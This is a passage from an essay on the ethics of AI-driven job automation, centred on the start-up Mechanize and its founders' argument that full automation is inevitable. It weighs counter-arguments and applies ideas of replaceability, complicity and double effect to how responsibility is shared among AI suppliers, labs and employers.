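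Many real cases fall short of this. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a large call-centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting. It also reports that the head of TaskUs, a rival, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. An applicant in Manila learns little from either figure. But if managers turn such a target into a hiring plan for each site and quarter, they have the information she needs, and they should not let her move cities for a training course that won't lead to a job.

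A firm could avoid the duty by never making a firm decision to hire fewer beginners. It might hire 160 graduates one year and 120 the next, and describe each cut as temporary. To deal with this, large employers could publish the number of beginners they hired last year and the range they expect to hire next year. A range of 100 to 140 would not bind them, but a student would learn more from it than from a general article about the future of work. The reporting duty that California dropped from its notice law would have partly achieved this.

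Colleges also have specific information. A college recruiting computer science students this winter knows, or could find out by asking them, how many of last summer's graduates found work that used their degree, and it can print the figure in its brochure. Neumont, however, could not have known in 2022 what the job market would be like for the class of 2026.

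## Mechanize in 2025: engineers who say full automation is inevitable

In April 2025 three AI researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founded Mechanize in the hope of automating every career, whereas few of the firms that now hire fewer graduates set out to close a career to anyone. They announced in *Mechanize, Inc* (2025) that their start-up would enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured the potential market by adding up people's wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed Besiroglu for the announcement.

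Norbert Wiener also expected factories without employees, but he refused to help build them. The founders of Mechanize think refusing would change almost nothing, so they would rather speed up automation.

### What the company builds

Mechanize sells training environments to AI labs. An engineer sets a task, such as adding a feature to an existing program, and writes a grader that scores the result. The lab has a model attempt the task many times and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Mechanize compares each task to a take-home test for a job applicant. In May 2026 the company released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

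Mechanize started with software because a computer can grade code, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). It doesn't train models itself or sell anything to the employers who might replace workers with them.

By the summer of 2026 Mechanize had about 35 staff and a valuation of $500 million. Dina reported in August that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the company's technology. According to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Google had completed the hiring deal by September, and Besiroglu had joined its AI division, Google DeepMind, in August.

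### The argument that nobody can stop it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people would prefer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defended a strong version of it in October 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in roughly a fixed order, usually soon after they become possible.
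2. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, competition ensures that somebody develops and uses it.
3. AI that replaces workers completely will have such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
4. So full automation will come, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.
5. The benefits will probably far exceed the costs, so hastening it is better.

They support the first step with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues also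 estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

They discuss two apparent exceptions to the second step. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning has hardly tested anyone's restraint because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, and many countries built those despite efforts to stop them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption in the 1990s also failed.

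The third step rests on an example about cleaning. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring vast material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

### Technologies that people delayed or redirected

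In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago names the founders' view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to give people AI models trained to act on their behalf, so he has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. He responds to the founders' historical examples with his own. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

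These examples count against the claim that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim about overwhelming advantages, since a toy wheel or an astronomical calculator didn't threaten anybody's rivals. But Drago points out that the second claim is hard to test. If people don't develop a technology, a determinist can always reply that its advantage must not have been large enough.

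Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar power could not compete with coal for a long time, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and it became competitive. The price fell partly because people had decided to pay for an inferior product, though a determinist can still say that price settled the outcome in the end. Drago hopes that AI which assists workers could improve in the same way. This is uncertain, particularly because AI agents were much clumsier when he was writing than they are now.

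The list of simultaneous inventions also supports less than Barnett and colleagues conclude from it. It shows that Gray would have invented the telephone without Bell, but it doesn't rule out that a law could have stopped both men. The list is also one-sided, because inventions that nobody made leave no record.

The telephone's later history is as relevant to the inevitability argument as its invention. Two inventors filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, but the American network didn't finish replacing its manual exchanges until 1978, 86 years after the first automatic one opened. Nuclear weapons are also a mixed example of inevitability. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do.

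Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, but they think this matters little because the outcome stays the same. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to a 55-year-old worker, because it may last the rest of their career.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has studied how people might gradually lose influence to machines, objects that the founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at making decisions together. He also suspects that people who stake their careers and fortunes on automation will try hard not to see that they have a choice. That may be true, but it would not make their argument wrong, and anyone who sells an alternative is tempted to believe that a choice exists.

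### Inevitability and innocence

Even if the determinists are right that machines will eventually do all paid work, people may still be responsible for bringing this about. A doctor who carelessly kills a patient a year early cannot plead that everyone dies eventually, because the patient had a claim to that year. People can also bring about the same result decently or badly. If a block of flats is certain to come down within ten years, the landlord can give the tenants a year to move or demolish the building the next morning.

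The founders' case for their work seems to depend little on inevitability. If full automation will be good for people, that is a reason to hasten it whether or not it is inevitable, and if it will be very bad, its inevitability is hardly a reason to bring it about sooner. The fourth step could at most show that refusing is useless, so Barnett and colleagues need the fifth to show that helping is right.

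The fifth step is much weaker than the essay's tone suggests. Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a hundred. The outcome could still be good if people can live on investments, government payments or charity instead. The Decoder reports that Mechanize expects policies such as a universal basic income to support displaced workers, and Barnett and colleagues have argued that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale.

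Drago replies that governments do this partly because they need people to work and pay taxes. He compares an automated economy to a state that lives on oil. Qatar shares its wealth with its citizens, but many oil states have neglected theirs because their revenue comes from oil rather than taxpayers. Nobody knows which kind of state full automation would produce, and Barnett himself has written that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Someone who forecasts a one-in-three chance of wages too low to live on cannot later claim ignorance, and he has a special reason to make sure the payments exist before the wages disappear.

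Drago also compares "the incentives made me do it" to a soldier's excuse that he was following orders. The comparison is unfair to soldiers, who may go to prison if they disobey. An engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize, which has advertised salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, will probably still earn a good salary somewhere else.

### George and the replaceability argument

The replaceability argument is that an act makes no moral difference because someone else would have done it anyway. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams tested it with the story of George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins,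 and that if he refuses, the post will go to a chemist without scruples who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

If only results matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams thought this was wrong. He argued that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, and that a theory which treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up leaves no room for his integrity.

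An engineer with an offer from Mechanize probably isn't desperate for money, and she would be working on a program that checks maps rather than on nerve gas. But a recruiter may make the same argument to her, that if she says no, another engineer will soon write the same training tasks.

An engineer may well be right that someone else would do the work if she refused, but that does not make wrongful work acceptable. If ten people apply for a job as a contract killer, the one who gets it and carries out the killing is a murderer, even though the victim would have died anyway. Being replaceable does reduce the good her refusal would do, so it may be unreasonable to expect her to give up her income or her visa by refusing work that a colleague would finish the same week. An engineer who thinks the work is acceptable does not need to argue that she is replaceable.

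It is also unclear how replaceable these engineers are. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell training environments, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to Barber and Denain. So if Mechanize had never existed, the labs would have bought from someone else. But the deal that Google was discussing came to about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 employees. Part of that would have paid for the technology, and even a few months' lead may be worth a great deal to Google, but companies rarely pay so much for people they could quickly replace.

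Refusals sometimes stop a project. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the work with other companies. More often, organisations abandon projects for practical reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, lists shortage of money, legal worries and technical trouble alongside ethical objections, and finds that the reasons often have little to do with ethics. An engineer who wants her employer to drop a plan might do better to show that it will be expensive or expose the company to lawsuits. These cases suggest that people can stop a particular project, but they don't show whether anyone can stop the technology.

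### What one engineer causes

Suppose one engineer's work causes 10,000 workers to lose their jobs a month sooner than they otherwise would. Each earns $5,000 a month and has ten years left before retirement. After the job loss, each is out of work for six months and then earns $4,500 a month.

It might seem that she has cost each of them a month's pay. But if they lose their jobs a month earlier, they also find new ones a month earlier. The six months without work would have come anyway. In effect, each worker exchanges a month at $5,000 for a month at $4,500, and so loses $500. If they never find other work, each loses the full $5,000. The answer also depends on whether she is compared with nobody or with the person who would have had her job:

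| What counts as the engineer's effect | Workers' total loss |
|---|---|
| the whole displacement | $870 million |
| one month earlier, and the workers never find other jobs | $50 million |
| one month earlier, and the workers find other jobs | $5 million |
| three days earlier, because the next applicant would have brought it forward by 27 days | $0.5 million |

The first figure, $87,000 a worker, is the loss of six months' pay and then $500 a month for nine and a half years. If the workers would have been displaced without the engineer, she made no difference to whether they suffered that loss, and in that sense she did not cause it. She did contribute to it, as a man who helps push a car off a cliff contributes even if his friends could have managed without him.

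Averages can hide larger effects. A few workers may be due to lose their jobs two weeks before they qualify for a pension, and a month's delay would let them qualify. A delay is also worth more to workers who know about it. Swedish workers who received an extra month's notice used it to look for another job, but workers aren't told when an engineer's refusal has delayed their layoffs.

Other people also benefit from the month. If the software costs $1,000 a month for each job it does, employers save $40 million that month, which owners and customers share. This is far more than $5 million but less than $50 million, so by this reckoning, hastening the change does more good than harm only if the workers find other jobs.

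The same standard has to apply to the losses and the benefits, so an engineer who says the jobs would have gone anyway must accept that the benefits would have come anyway. Barnett and colleagues want to bring forward medical cures. If a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year arrives a month sooner, it could save 50,000 lives. But if a month matters for patients, it also matters for a clerk who loses her job a month sooner, and the work of someone who writes coding tasks is only remotely connected to either outcome. The patients' gain may justify hastening the change, but the clerk still has a claim to help because that gain doesn't replace her income.

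### Many hands and complicity

In practice nobody could trace those 10,000 jobs to one engineer. She writes training tasks with colleagues. A lab combines them with tasks from other suppliers, trains a model and sells access to it, and a manager at the map company decides to buy. When many people contribute to one outcome, it is difficult to assign responsibility for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

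Each person's responsibility for a harm does not shrink to almost nothing just because many people took part. The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed this with an example a few years before Thompson's paper. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they return, and each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed no one, but a hundred villagers still go hungry. What the bandits do together is as bad as before, and their number does not make any of them innocent.

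Holding one person responsible therefore doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility, though how much each person bears can still vary with their role. Mechanize has also advertised for an office concierge to order meals and run errands. The concierge would save the engineers time and so contribute a little to automation. But it would be silly to hold the concierge answerable for it in the way the founders are, because the founders chose the company's purpose and the concierge has no say in what it builds.

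Complicity is a narrower idea that applies to people who contribute to a wrong someone else controls. A driver who takes a burglar to a house is complicit if he knows, or obviously should know, what his passenger intends, but not otherwise. Complicity also requires that there be a wrong. If the map company gives a year's notice, retrains the checkers it can use and pays the others properly, its suppliers have contributed to a loss but perhaps not to a wrong.

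If the company instead hides the plan until the last morning, it is still mostly responsible for doing so. The engineer at Mechanize has never heard of the clerk and cannot make the manager tell the truth. A salesman for the mapping software who advises the manager to keep quiet until noon on Tuesday is much more involved, although he has no more control over the final decision than the engineer does.

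The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a common project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. On this view, people at Mechanize who share its aim are accountable for the automation of programming, even though 34 others also worked on it. But they are not accountable for every lie an employer tells workers, because lying to workers is not part of the project they joined.

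### Aim, means or side effect

Many philosophers think that causing harm on purpose is harder to justify than causing it as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory may know that people next door will die, but he would be glad if they were all away. A pilot who bombs a town to terrify the survivors needs people to die. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the plan would fail without the harm.

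The founders of Mechanize plainly intend machines to do people's work, but that does not show they intend the harm to workers. If a government paid every displaced worker their old salary for life, the founders would still get the abundance they hope for and would presumably be delighted, so poverty is neither their aim nor their means. The same is true of wasted skill and the loss of a colleague's respect.

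Ending people's employment is harder to describe as a side effect. The map company saves money only if it dismisses checkers. If it kept all forty on full pay with nothing to do, it would have little reason to buy the software. A developer that measures its market by the world's wages is counting on many customers to reason this way, unless it expects AI mainly to do extra work that nobody does now. AI does sometimes do such work. For example, a publisher might use the software to map footpaths it could never afford to survey, without dismissing anyone.

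So the loss of jobs is partly a means, while the hardship that follows is a side effect. Using job loss as a means is not necessarily wrong. A candidate for a post intends to get it instead of her rivals, and Mill thought that the rivals had no legitimate complaint. Workers may likewise have no legitimate complaint against a developer whose product competes with them. The intention counts more heavily against someone who breaks a duty to the worker, and that is more often the employer.

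Calling the hardship a side effect isn't enough to excuse a developer either. The usual rule allows a person to cause a foreseen harm only if the benefit is large enough and he does what he reasonably can to reduce the harm. The pilot, for example, has to choose the hour when the fewest people are next door. Merely expecting a basic income to rescue displaced workers doesn't reduce the harm, but a company that expects one could put money or effort into getting it passed.

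### Developer and deployer

Mechanize stands a step behind even the developer, since it supplies the lab that builds the model. The companies along this chain control different things:

| | What it decides | What it usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | which skills its tasks train | which kinds of work may be at risk |
| the AI lab | when to release a model, at what price and on what terms | which industries are buying |
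| the employer | whether to dismiss people, when and how | who will go and on what date |

Experts disagree about how far back along such a chain responsibility extends. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, developers of general-purpose AI received some of the highest ratings, but some participants denied that AI suppliers are responsible at all for jobs lost to AI. The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing how others answered.

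Their view is reasonable for many general tools. The people who wrote the first spreadsheet programs put a lot of bookkeeping clerks out of work, and few would say that they owed those clerks anything. The programmers could not know who would buy their software or how buyers would use it. The view is less convincing when a supplier presents replacing workers as the purpose of its product. Mechanize cannot easily say that employers who use its work to replace employees are misusing it.

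Even then, her employer controlled most of what the clerk could have complained about on Tuesday. Mechanize didn't choose noon as the deadline or keep the contract secret from her, and an AI lab could not have offered her another job at the map company. So the employer can't pass its duties towards her to a supplier by saying that the software made her redundant. Developers have broader duties that come earlier. They can publish what their tests show about what kinds of work their models will soon be able to do, and they can accept a tax to help people whose employers have gone bankrupt.

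The same company can develop the software and lay off the workers. Google develops AI and employs many programmers. If it uses what it learned from Mechanize to replace some of them, it will know what the software can do, who will lose their jobs and when, and it will have no one else to pass the responsibility to.

Mechanize's engineers are unusual in trying to automate their own occupation first. They know their jobs are at risk and have a better idea than most people of how soon they might lose them. They also earn enough to save for that possibility and could work elsewhere. If they eventually lose their jobs because of their work, it would be fair to say they accepted the risk, but the same would not be true of a programmer in Leeds who has never heard of Mechanize.
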